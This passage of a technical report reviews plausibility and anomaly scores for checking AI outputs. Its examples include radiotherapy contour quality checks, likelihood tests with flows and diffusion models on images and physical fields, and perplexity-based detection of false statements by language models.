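| Left and right volume (mL) | Largest z-score (limit 3.4) | D² (limit 13.8) | Autoencoder error per kidney (limit 22 mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 and 115 | 1.5, passes | 45, flagged | 45 mL, flagged |
| 205 and 205 | 1.5, passes | 2.4, passes | 0 mL, passes |
| 190 and 130 | 1.0, passes | 20, flagged | 30 mL, flagged |
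| 400 and 400 | 8.0, flagged | 67, flagged | 0 mL, passes |

More elaborate autoencoders are less predictable than this one but can have the same blind spot, so it is sensible to run a z-score check alongside them.

### The Mayo Clinic test on head and neck contours

In 2024, Brooks and colleagues compared the largest z-score, the Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder on the Mayo Clinic contours. They used 80% of the 490 curated patient sets as the reference and split the rest equally between tuning and a final test. For each of the 42 organ types, they calculated 20 measurements covering position relative to the brainstem, orientation, volume, shape and CT brightness. Their cleaning rule used a cutoff of twelve median absolute deviations and removed at most 3.6% of the reference for any organ.

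The team had no collection of real errors, so a medical physicist in the group edited correct contours to imitate mistakes seen in the clinic. This produced 190 seeded errors for tuning and 37 for the test. The physicist rated 111 of the 227 errors as major, meaning they would matter in nearly any treatment, and the other 116 as moderate.

The researchers first compared the scores by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong contour has a higher distance score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the test set, the AUC was 0.922 for the largest z-score and 0.939 for each of the other two scores. With only 37 errors, a gap this small is weak evidence that the other two are better.

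They then added a check on how organs relate to each other. For selected pairs, mostly close neighbours, they measured the shortest distance between the contours and the share of one that overlapped the other. Because a distance can't be negative and a share must lie between zero and one, they fitted a gamma distribution to the distances and a beta distribution to the shares instead of bell curves. The check flagged a pair that fell outside the 99th-percentile limits at either end by more than 2 mm for distance or 0.02 for overlap. Another check counted the separate pieces in each contour. A contour failed overall if any check flagged it.

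| Score | Wrong contours flagged, of 37: alone | Wrong contours flagged: with added checks | Correct contours flagged, of 2,005: alone | Correct contours flagged: with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest z-score | 27 | 31 | 194 | 157 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32 | 33 | 326 | 186 |
| Autoencoder | 31 | 32 | 214 | 226 |

The additional checks could reduce false alarms because the researchers retuned the thresholds after combining the checks. The relationship check caught some of the errors, so the z-score and Mahalanobis limits could be looser. It also caught 15 of the 34 errors in the tuning set that all three single-contour scores missed.

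After this addition, the simplest score performed almost as well as the best. The Mahalanobis version found two more errors than the z-score version but also raised 29 more false alarms. The gap may be small because the researchers had already removed most measurements with correlations above about 0.7, which left less correlation for the Mahalanobis distance to adjust for. Even the best result, 33 of 37 errors found, is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 75% to 96%. Each patient has about 40 contours, so all three versions also flagged several correct contours per patient.

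The larger tuning set gives a better idea of which errors are hard to find, although the researchers also chose their thresholds on it. The autoencoder version detected 97% of contours in the wrong place, 87% of boundary errors, 83% of stray or jagged slices (of which there were very few), and 81% of errors that added or removed a chunk of volume. It detected 92% of major errors and 81% of moderate ones. Sensitivity also varied between organs and was only 60% for the worst, but some organs had about five seeded errors each.

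Every version missed some errors, including several contours of the oesophagus, lungs or brachial plexus (nerves running from the neck to the arm) that left out part of the organ. Head and neck scans often cut these organs off, so the reference contains many correct contours that are also incomplete. The checks also missed small boundary shifts and volume changes that were minor relative to the organ's size, since these barely alter the measurements.

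The correct contours that every version flagged often belonged to patients with unusual anatomy or an unusual position on the table. Others came from scans with metal artefacts, the streaks that dental fillings and implants cause. Some had slightly inaccurate boundaries that made no clinical difference, so they were not entirely false alarms.

The relationship check had an easier task in this test than it would in a clinic, because the researchers compared every wrong contour with correct neighbours. In practice, an odd overlap shows only that at least one of the two contours is wrong, so a person has to inspect both. The seeded errors may also have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

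### Tests since 2024

The Mayo Clinic study used contours from one organisation. Joham and colleagues tested whether a Mahalanobis distance based on shape still works at hospitals whose scans differ from the reference. They used prostate scans from five other hospitals and hippocampus scans from two other collections. For each cut-off, they calculated the average error among the contours a clinic would accept and measured how far it exceeded the average error under a perfect ranking, with zero excess being ideal.

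Within individual hospitals, the shape score had an average excess of 2.8 percentage points on the prostate and 2.6 on the hippocampus. A more laborious method, which aligns each new scan with every reference scan, averaged 2.2 and 1.9, but these differences could be due to chance. Comparing the contours from five versions of the same AI model worked clearly better on the hippocampus, but a clinic that buys finished software usually can't access the separate versions.

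When the researchers took measurements from the whole image instead of the contour, the excess rose to 5.6 points on the prostate and 4.0 on the hippocampus. On the prostate, a score could do well just by distinguishing between hospitals, because the AI's average overlap with the correct contour ranged from 18% at one hospital to 89% at another. One whole-image score had an excess of 5.5 points when the researchers ranked all prostate cases together, but 7.5 when they ranked cases within each hospital. The within-hospital figure is the relevant one for a clinic that wants to find the bad contours among its own patients.

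Small boundary shifts remain difficult to detect. In *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026) replaced the short list of measurements with the whole contour and the surrounding CT scan. They compared a variational autoencoder, which compresses the scan and contour together, with a diffusion model, which scrambles and rebuilds the contour but leaves the scan intact. For both models, the distance score was the disagreement between the submitted and rebuilt contours.

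After the researchers removed two slices (about 4 mm) from the top of the brainstem, disagreement in that region rose from 0.08 to 1.11 voxels with the diffusion model. The autoencoder's disagreement did not rise significantly. Compression may have blurred the scan so much that the autoencoder produced a generic brainstem shape instead. When the researchers added one or two slices to the top, neither model detected the change. Disagreement fell, from about 0.65 to 0.41 voxels for one extra slice with the diffusion model. Clinicians had drawn many of the reference contours before clear guidelines existed, and the added slices may have moved the contour closer to the average of these inconsistent contours.

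Even a precise measure of shape does not show whether an error matters for the patient, because a 4 mm shift matters more next to the tumour than far from it. Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, therefore combined a check on the geometry of brain contours with a separate prediction of the effect on radiation dose. They report that the approach identifies 96% of critical organs. In routine practice, people still do most of this checking. A recent review, *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, says this is because a geometrically acceptable contour is not always clinically acceptable.

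### Fixed rules

Some errors can be detected without a reference distribution, using simple rules such as that a heart should be in one piece and a left kidney should be on the left. *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations* (Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues, 2024) applied such rules to 9.5 million contours that the program TotalSegmentator had drawn on more than 125,000 chest scans. There were too many contours to review by hand, and no expert contours to compare them with.

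They used four rules. The contour had to leave at least one empty slice above and below it, which suggests that the scan covers the whole organ. It also had to be one connected piece, lie on the correct side of the body, and have a volume of at least 5 mL.

Pass rates varied widely. For 55 of 56 paired structures, more than 95% of contours were on the correct side. More than 98% of heart-chamber contours were in one piece, compared with only 13% of portal and splenic vein contours. Only 34 of 104 structures passed the completeness rule in over 90% of cases, mostly because chest scans cut off organs in the neck and abdomen.

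A nearly perfect contour with one stray voxel fails the one-piece rule, so these figures are not error rates. The researchers took the 5 mL limit from the average volume of the adrenal gland, the smallest organ on their list, so that rule probably rejects many correct adrenal contours. Left and right ribs usually matched more closely in volume after the researchers removed the failures, which is indirect evidence that the rules work. The completeness and one-piece rules accounted for most of this effect.

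Some bad contours passed all four rules. In one scan, the program had labelled part of a vertebra as the twelfth rib and part of the real twelfth rib as the eleventh. Both contours were in one piece, on the correct side and large enough. A reference distribution for the shape and position of each rib might have caught these errors. The rules also can't test whether a boundary follows the edge of the organ, and neither can scores based on a few measurements.

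Rules and scores work well together because they miss different errors. The completeness rule could help with the partial organs that the Mayo Clinic checks missed. If a lung contour stops short of the scan's last slice, the missing part wasn't cut off by the edge of the scan, so the software could compare the contour only with complete lungs. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* found fragmented contours of the liver, stomach and kidneys, which a one-piece rule can catch. It also found contours that extended far into neighbouring organs, which a score for overlap is better at detecting.

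Scoring needs a rule for missing measurements. In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,968 records from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Two trained models had predicted which contours were safe to pass without review. In 1,167 of the records, the contouring program had drawn nothing even though the organ was there. Both models passed all of these empty contours, which made up about 76% of everything they passed. The records include early stages of the contouring program's training, so they don't show how often a finished program leaves organs out.

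The fault came from how the researchers' system labelled errors. It looked for discrepancies in radiation dose. An empty contour has no dose to measure, and the system counted a missing measurement as no error. In a second test on public data, a similar model had a respectable AUC of 0.833 but passed all 544 contours with missing measurements. The researchers had deliberately emptied nearly all of these contours. A rule that sent contours with missing measurements to a person stopped all 544 and left the other 1,034 passes unchanged. On the tuning data, a stricter threshold could not replace this rule, because the model rated the empty contours as the safest of all.

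These models predicted errors directly instead of measuring distance from a reference. But a distance score has the same weakness if the software replaces a missing measurement with the reference mean, since that measurement's z-score is then zero.

### Showing reviewers what is abnormal

A single score is enough if a flag always leads to the same action, such as redrawing the contour, or if a reviewer can inspect the whole output at a glance. For a long or complicated output, it helps to know where to look, and the largest z-score identifies a specific measurement to check. Given its results at the Mayo Clinic, it is a reasonable first choice when there are only a few measurements and the developer can add the relationships that matter, such as the difference between two kidneys.

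The Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder each give one number for the whole contour. Brooks and colleagues suggest calculating z-scores afterwards to explain an autoencoder's flag, but they acknowledge that the two methods may disagree. In the kidney example, the autoencoder would flag the contours, but the z-scores would show that both volumes were ordinary. A reviewer would need to know that the kidneys differ by 90 mL.

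In *Predictive modeling using shape statistics for interpretable and robust quality assurance*, Wooten, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on 260 acceptable kidney contours and 52 deliberately bad ones. They explained each flag with Shapley values, which estimate how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. The model's AUC was 0.937, but at the standard cut-off it missed 16 of the 52 bad contours. A lower cut-off raised average sensitivity to 89% but reduced specificity from 98% to 88%. Because the model learned from known errors, it may do worse on kinds of error that the training set lacked.

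The software for Shapley values could handle only 13 measurements, so the researchers cut their list from 80 to 10. The smaller model performed almost as well, missing 15 bad contours instead of 16 and flagging 10 good ones instead of 5. They then ran the method on 36 new contours, and a specialist found errors in four of the six it flagged.

For boundary errors, a picture can be more useful than a list of measurements. Dronne and colleagues' method maps where the submitted and rebuilt contours disagree, so a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious slices. None of these studies measured whether such explanations save reviewers time.

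## Scoring images and physical fields with learned densities

A weather forecast on a grid of 128 by 128 points contains 16,384 values. Calculating its Mahalanobis distance would require about 134 million variances and covariances, far more than any realistic collection of forecasts could determine. Summary measurements such as the mean and the maximum would be easy to score, but they would not reveal that a storm was in the wrong place. Developers therefore train a neural network on the reference images or fields and use it to estimate the density of the whole output. The network can learn from fewer examples because it applies the same learned patterns at every position. One network described below was trained on 1,000 pairs of fields.

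### How a network calculates a log-likelihood

A normalizing flow is a network that converts an image into a list of the same length, in which each number should look like an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The conversion is reversible, so different images always give different lists. During training, the software adjusts the network to make the reference images as likely as possible. The log-likelihood of a new image x is then

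log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|

Here f(x) is the list and p_z is the bell-curve density, which is easy to calculate. The second term corrects for stretching. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 mL and the network divides the measurement by 10. Values 10 mL apart are then one unit apart, so the density per millilitre is a tenth of the density per unit. For a whole image, the correction comes from a large table of derivatives, but developers design flows so that the correction is simple to calculate. A typical layer leaves half the numbers unchanged and uses them to set the scale and shift for the other half. Its correction is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

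A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Developers mostly use it to generate new images, starting from pure noise and cleaning it step by step. At every noise level, the trained network also indicates how an image would have to change to become more likely. These directions define a smooth path between noise and images, and software can follow it backwards to turn a given image into noise. The log-likelihood again combines a bell-curve density with a correction for stretching, which now builds up along the path:

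log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) − ∫₀ᵀ ½σₜ² (∇·s)(z(t); t) dt

In this formula, z(0) is the image, z(T) is the noise at the end of the path, σₜ is the noise level and s is the direction the network outputs. The divergence ∇·s measures how neighbouring paths spread apart or draw together. Calculating it exactly would take too long for a large image, so software estimates it with a few random vectors.

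### Why a very high score can be a bad sign

Suppose an acceptable output consists of 1,000 independent values, each from a standard bell curve. If r is the output's distance from zero (the square root of the sum of the squared values), then

log p(x) = −919 − r²/2

The density is highest when every value is zero. But in real outputs the squared values average one, so r² is about 1,000 and the outputs lie about 31.6 from zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Their log-likelihood is about −1,419, give or take 22. The all-zero output has a log-likelihood of −919, so its density is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical output, although it would never occur in practice.

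A coin that lands heads 60% of the time behaves the same way. Its most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence it produces has about 600 heads, because there are so many more of those sequences.

A check that flags only low scores would therefore give a blank output the best score of all. It would also pass outputs that are too smooth, a common fault in predictions. When a predictor can't determine which of several outcomes will occur, it often returns something close to their average, which lacks the fine detail of any real outcome. In the example, halving every value raises the log-likelihood to about −1,044, far above that of a correct output, so the check would miss this severe smoothing. It would catch the smaller error of making every value 10% too large, which lowers the log-likelihood to about −1,524, nearly five standard deviations below the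 average.

The remedy proposed by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, is to flag scores that are unusual in either direction. For a single output, their distance score is

distance = |−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the reference. They estimated H from the training images, which worked markedly better than using images the model had generated. They set the threshold by resampling acceptable images that they had kept out of training. In the example, this test flags the all-zero output, which is about 22 standard deviations above the average log-likelihood.

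The test still reduces an output to one number, so it can miss large errors. An output with one value of 31.6 and 999 zeros is at the right distance from zero and passes, although an ordinary z-score on that value would catch it. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the test can fail when another source's typical outputs also lie within the model's typical set. They also found that the test's ability to separate the same two image collections varied drastically between types of generative model.

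### House numbers that outscored photographs

The typicality test responded to an earlier finding. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They reported the scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

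The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers 2.389. Since each image has 3,072 values, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Images of one constant colour scored as even more likely, at 0.589 bits per value. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference.

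The researchers explained this result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The house numbers resemble the outputs in the earlier example whose values were too close to zero. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The researchers' mathematical argument is an approximation for a simplified type of flow, so it doesn't prove that variance is the whole cause in other models. The effect also didn't occur in reverse, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs.

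Another response is to compare two likelihoods. The score is the first model's log-likelihood minus that of a second model trained on distorted copies of the reference images. Features that both models capture, such as a plain background, should largely cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested this on the same two collections while changing the brightness of the house numbers. One version had an AUC of 0.947 at normal brightness but 0.312, which is worse than guessing, when the images were 1.8 times as bright. A version that used random distortions scored 0.050 even at normal brightness. The steadiest method in the comparison, a version of RND, stayed between 0.944 and 0.993. It measures how well one network can predict the output of another and doesn't use a likelihood.

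These methods can correct a particular failure, but their success depends on how the images differ, so a developer would need to test them on the kinds of wrong output the AI system produces.

### Scoring the input and output together

A forecast can look like real weather and still be wrong for today's conditions. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore score the input x and the prediction y_pred as a pair:

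log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

The first term measures how common the input is, and the second acts as a conditional reference by measuring how well the prediction fits that input. A diffusion model learns the joint density from inputs paired with correct outputs. Its training doesn't involve the predictor, so it can check several predictors of the same quantity.

Two small examples show why both terms are useful. In one, a network learned simple functions from data in which negative inputs were a tenth as common as positive ones. Its errors were 3 to 10 times larger on the negative inputs, where log p(x) is low. In the other, both kinds of input were equally common, but the function was a slow wave for negative inputs and a very fast one for positive inputs. The network learned the slow wave but returned roughly the average of the fast one.

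In the second example, correct pairs lie close to a single curve in the slow half but spread over an area in the fast half. The density is therefore lower in the fast half, where the network fails, and the joint score drops there. But it would drop about as much for a correct answer, because the density in that half is nearly even. So the score partly reflects how difficult a prediction is, whether or not the prediction is wrong.

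To set the threshold, the researchers scored 32 cases from the training data and used

threshold = median − 1.5 × standard deviation

If the scores follow a bell curve, this flags about 7% of cases like those in training. The researchers did not use a separate calibration set, so if the networks fit their training cases better than new ones, the check will flag more than 7% of new cases. Later sections cover thresholds with firmer guarantees.

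An error counted as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors in the same kind of sample. With 32 cases, that threshold depends on the two or three largest errors, so the definition of a wrong output is imprecise.

### Results for waves, fluids, humidity and tumours

The researchers tested the method on simulated waves, on fluid flows governed by the Navier-Stokes equations, on humidity forecasts and on brain scans. For the hardest flow test, they trained the predictor on a mixture of three families of starting conditions and tested it on six. They trained the humidity predictor on South American data and used it to make 12-hour forecasts for South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia.

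The main text of the ICLR 2026 version defines a false positive in two opposite ways. The supplement resolves this by defining it as an output that passes despite a large error, which this report calls a missed error. Accuracy and the two error rates add up to one, so the published rates are shares of all outputs. The table translates the rates accordingly. The sensitivities follow from the published false discovery rates, which under the supplement's definitions give the share of large errors that passed.

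| Test | Accuracy | AUC | Missed errors, share of all outputs | False alarms, share of all outputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.855 | 0.936 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 87% |
| Flows, one training family | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% | over 99% |
| Flows, three training families | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 98% |
| Humidity | 0.956 | 0.992 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 95% |
| Brain tumours | 0.743 | 0.808 | 7.7% | 18.0% | 75% |

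The tests contained far more errors than a working system should produce. Judging from the figures, about 37% of predictions in the mixed-flow test and 30% in the brain test had large errors. If such errors were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

The flow results may also overstate how well the method works because the families differ so much in difficulty. In the examples from the mixed-flow test, the error was 0.019 for one family and 0.451 for another. A score can get a high AUC by separating such families, as with the hospitals in the prostate study by Joham and colleagues. It may be much less able to find the worst predictions within one family.

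The researchers set the threshold for the mixed flows using only two of the three training families. They left out the third, whose starting conditions were sums of sine waves, because the predictor still made large errors on it after training. A developer could do the same, since training data include the correct answers, but the reported accuracy depends on that choice as well as on the score.

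The sine-wave family also shows why scoring the input alone is not enough. Its inputs had the highest log p(x) of all six families, yet the predictions were poor because the predictor needed many more examples of these flows. Across the mixed-flow test, Raonić and colleagues found no clear relation between log p(x) and error. Accuracy fell from 0.947 with the joint score to 0.404 with the input alone. Four other scores from a diffusion model of the inputs did little better, at 0.484 to 0.487.

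The evidence for scoring input and output together is stronger than the evidence for using likelihood to do it. On the mixed flows, likelihood clearly beat four other joint scores from the same diffusion model, none of which exceeded an accuracy of 0.788. It also had the best average accuracy over all five tests, 0.899 against 0.886 for the runner-up, but three of the four alternatives would have had a higher average without the mixed flows.

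On the wave problem, the researchers also tried two scores based on the predictor's own uncertainty, which switch off random parts of the predictor and measure how much its answer changes. The better one reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.955 for the joint likelihood with the same type of predictor. Computing the likelihood took about 0.2 seconds per output with 32 random vectors and 0.02 seconds with two, which worked equally well.

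The diffusion model needs enough training before its scores are meaningful. On the wave problem, the median log-likelihood stayed near zero for the first 150 passes through the training data, and a clear relation with error appeared only later. After about 400 passes, further training changed little.

With about 64 test cases whose answers are known, the score can also be used to estimate the error. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to these cases and drew a band around it wide enough to cover 75% of the deviations. For one wave prediction, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02 and the actual error was 0.227. For a sine-wave flow, the estimate was 0.578 ± 0.022, but the actual error was 0.451. The band has the same width everywhere, so it can be much too narrow where errors are large.

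### Blank masks and smooth forecasts

In the brain test, a program marked tumours on two-dimensional slices of MRI scans. It had been trained on one type of scan from patients with high-grade tumours. The researchers tested it on new patients of the same kind, on a different type of scan, on low-grade tumours and on slices seen from the side. Every test slice contained some tumour, so a blank mask was always wrong.

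Most of any slice is healthy tissue or empty background, so a mask with no tumour is very simple and correct nearly everywhere. To reduce the influence of the background, Raonić and colleagues replaced it with weak random noise while training the diffusion model. Outputs with low scores then mostly had large errors. When they trained the model without the noise, many of the highest scores belonged to blank masks, and the flagged outputs mostly had small errors, although a check should flag large ones.

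Even with the noise, the usual threshold of 1.5 standard deviations below the median was too lenient. The paper used 0.25 instead, after comparing results on the test scans, so the reported performance may be slightly optimistic. With this threshold, the check caught 74% of the worst failures, which include masks that missed the tumour entirely, compared with 61% at 0.5 standard deviations. However, the stricter threshold also produced false alarms on 32% of all outputs for new patients with the same tumour grade and scan type as in training.

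The researchers found a similar problem when they returned to photographs and house numbers. They gave the diffusion model each image with the class that a classifier had assigned to it, and house numbers again scored higher than photographs. When they made the class information noisier for uncertain answers, the two sets of scores overlapped. The scores usefully separated house numbers only from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. A threshold based on those photographs could therefore flag many correct but less confident answers.

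The humidity forecasts raise the opposite concern, that wrong outputs may pass. They were visibly too smooth, which the researchers attribute to missing information such as wind and pressure. The South American forecasts still received high likelihoods, and the threshold flags only low ones. Scoring the pair helps detect smoothing when the input almost determines the output, because a smoothed prediction is then far from any output the model scores as likely. When many outcomes are possible, their average can be more likely than any of them, as the all-zero output was in the example with 1,000 values. Adding an upper threshold would be sensible in such cases.

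### What the error bound assumes

Raonić and colleagues justify the joint score with an inequality:

log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y_pred) + a small remainder

Here ε is the predictor's average error on the training distribution, and α is a number between zero and one. The inequality's upper bound on the error decreases as the likelihood increases.

The derivation starts from the fact that large errors must be rare if the average error is small. If the average error is 0.0001, at most 1% of cases can have an error above 0.01. For the other 99%, the error multiplied by the density is also at most 0.01, provided the density never exceeds one. Dividing by the density gives an upper limit on the error that depends on the likelihood of the correct pair. The researchers then assume that the log-density changes smoothly with the output, which lets them replace the unknown correct output with the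 prediction.

The 99% covers only cases from the training distribution, so the inequality gives no guarantee for unfamiliar cases, which are the main reason for using the check.

The proof also requires that the density not exceed one. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed one, and the reported ones do, since their log-likelihoods are positive, around 5 for the flows and 16 to 20 for the wave examples. Where the density is below one, the derivation first establishes that the error is at most 0.01 whatever the likelihood, then divides that limit by the density, which only loosens it. So even when its assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that likelihood carries information about the error.

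The smoothness assumption is doubtful for equations with exact solutions. In the wave problem, each input has exactly one correct output, so correct pairs lie on an infinitely thin surface and the true density is zero everywhere else. The diffusion model can only estimate a blurred version of that density, and the inequality doesn't account for the blurring.

An upper bound on the error also doesn't limit how small the error can be, so a prediction with a low likelihood can still be accurate. The researchers call the relation heuristic and say its assumptions may not hold, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

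One of those experiments shows a limit on how developers can use the score. Raonić and colleagues used the same diffusion model to check several predictors on the wave problem. Within each predictor's outputs, lower likelihoods went with larger errors. But one predictor, C-FNO, had higher likelihoods than two others and also larger errors, so a developer who chose among the three by average score would have picked the least accurate.

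## Scoring free text with language-model probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score a finished text, software runs it through the model and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

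The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(text) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long texts score lower than short ones whatever their content. Most checks therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens, n, and many convert the result into perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log p(text) / n)

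Perplexity is a distance score, so higher is worse. A perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair coin toss. A very low perplexity can also be a warning sign, for the same reason that a blank image can have the highest likelihood.

Suppose a model scores two sentences of ten tokens each. The first gives an invented date for a real event. The date is a single token with probability 0.1, and the other nine tokens each have probability 0.8. The second sentence is true but unusually worded, and each of its tokens has probability 0.5.

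| Sentence | Probability of the whole sentence | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with an invented date | 1.3% | 1.54 | 0.1 |
| True, with unusual wording | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.5 |

The false sentence has the lower perplexity, but its least likely token, the invented date, is less probable than any token in the true sentence. In longer texts, a single unlikely token affects the average even less. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.8 and the date has 0.1, the perplexity is 1.28, compared with 1.25 if the date were as likely as the rest. *CausalGaze* (2026) also criticizes perplexity for averaging over tokens, which ignores that they contribute unevenly to a sentence.

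Like the largest z-score, the lowest-token score raises more false alarms when there is more to score. Many unlikely tokens, such as rare adjectives, are harmless. The score is more useful when limited to words that carry facts, such as names and dates.

Both scores measure the probability of a particular wording. If a model divides its probability equally among "US", "USA", "America" and "the United States", each form of the right answer gets at most 0.25, while a wrong answer to another question may get 0.6 because it has only one common wording. According to *CHORD* (2026), perplexity also depends on the answer's length and on how the model splits text into tokens, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

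### What comes before the text, and which model scores it

The same words get different scores depending on the text before them. In the hospital example, a doctor's note gives a potassium level of 6.1, but the copied value is 4.1. If a model scores "The potassium was 4.1" alone, it should give the wrong value a higher probability than the right one, because levels near 4 are much more common. Putting the question "What was this patient's potassium?" first makes potassium levels more likely than other words, but the question contains nothing about this patient's result.

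If the note comes first, 6.1 should become the more likely value because the model can copy it. The note then acts as a conditional reference, as the input did in Raonić and colleagues' joint score. But if the note also mentions last week's result of 4.1, that wrong value may score well too.

In *PROBELM*, Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024) used perplexity without a source document. They collected facts that editors had added to Wikidata, a public database, after a model's training data ended, and mixed each with ten less plausible alternatives. They then ranked the eleven by perplexity, presenting them as bare statements, completed sentences or answers to a question.

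In the main example, the training data end on 25 July 2011, one day before the Brazilian footballer Marcelo became a Spanish citizen. The model's score for "Marcelo is Spanish" was the same on both days, even though the statement was false on the first and true on the second. Across ten models, higher factual accuracy did not reliably go with better plausibility rankings.

If a separate model scores the text, the reference distribution is that model's training text, which contains false statements as well as true ones. When a model scores its own output, the score is closer to a measure of the model's confidence, and it tends to be favourable because models mostly choose tokens they assign a high probability.

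A separate model avoids this bias but may lack the necessary knowledge. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found a similar problem when they applied detectors trained on one model to another model's text. The detectors did worse on text from larger models, possibly because it included correct facts that the smaller models had not learned. The experiments below all use the writing model's own probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, so the results may not hold for a separate model.

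### How well likelihood detects false statements

Researchers often compare likelihood with semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect false answers. Semantic entropy reduces the problem of wording by looking at several answers to the same question. An entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, groups the answers that imply each other. The score is then

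semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If eight of ten answers name Paris in some form and two name Lyon, the score is 0.50. If all ten name Paris, it is zero. Semantic entropy is not a plausibility score as defined here, because it compares a model's answer with the model's other answers instead of an outside reference. Ten answers that repeat the same mistake also score zero.

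In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (rewritten multiple-choice questions). Their likelihood score was the average over all the tokens in an answer.

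Obeso and colleagues looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers, and scored each item by its least likely token. They used LongFact and HealthBench, which call for long answers on general and medical topics respectively. They also used TriviaQA, where they scored only the words that answered the question, and the mathematics problems in MATH, where they took the least likely token in the whole solution.

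Both teams also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is wrong. The table gives the AUC for each method. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Study | Questions | Likelihood or perplexity | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues, average of four models | TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.801 |
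| | BioASQ | 0.662 | 0.760 | 0.721 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.659 |
| Obeso and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.902 / 0.812 | 0.910 / 0.810 | 0.918 / 0.948 |
| | LongFact | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.854 / 0.867 |
| | HealthBench | 0.651 / 0.645 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.856 / 0.873 |
| | MATH | 0.714 / 0.780 | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.845 / 0.864 |

Phillips and colleagues found that average likelihood was a weak detector and that its quality varied between models. On TriviaQA, its AUC was 0.783 for Ministral 8B but 0.504 for Gemma 3 4B, which is no better than guessing. Each figure comes from about 150 test questions, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

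The two studies differ on how well likelihood works on TriviaQA. One probable reason is that Obeso and colleagues scored only the words that mattered, by their least likely token, while Phillips and colleagues averaged over the whole answer. But the studies also used different models and methods of marking answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

In long answers, the lowest-token score was much less effective. On LongFact with the 70B model, a perplexity threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine items caught only 30% of the invented ones. A simple probe caught 65% at the same false-alarm rate, but the researchers trained their probes on about 25,000 answers with labelled errors. A plausibility check needs only acceptable cases, so it can still be used where nobody has collected labelled errors.

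Errors in the long-answer labels probably lowered every method's AUC. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, produced the labels and agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test, it found 81% of deliberately inserted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The labels also omit many false statements in which every name is real, such as a sentence that credits a discovery to the wrong scientist. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to find such errors, because they contain no invented item to flag.

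### False answers with high certainty

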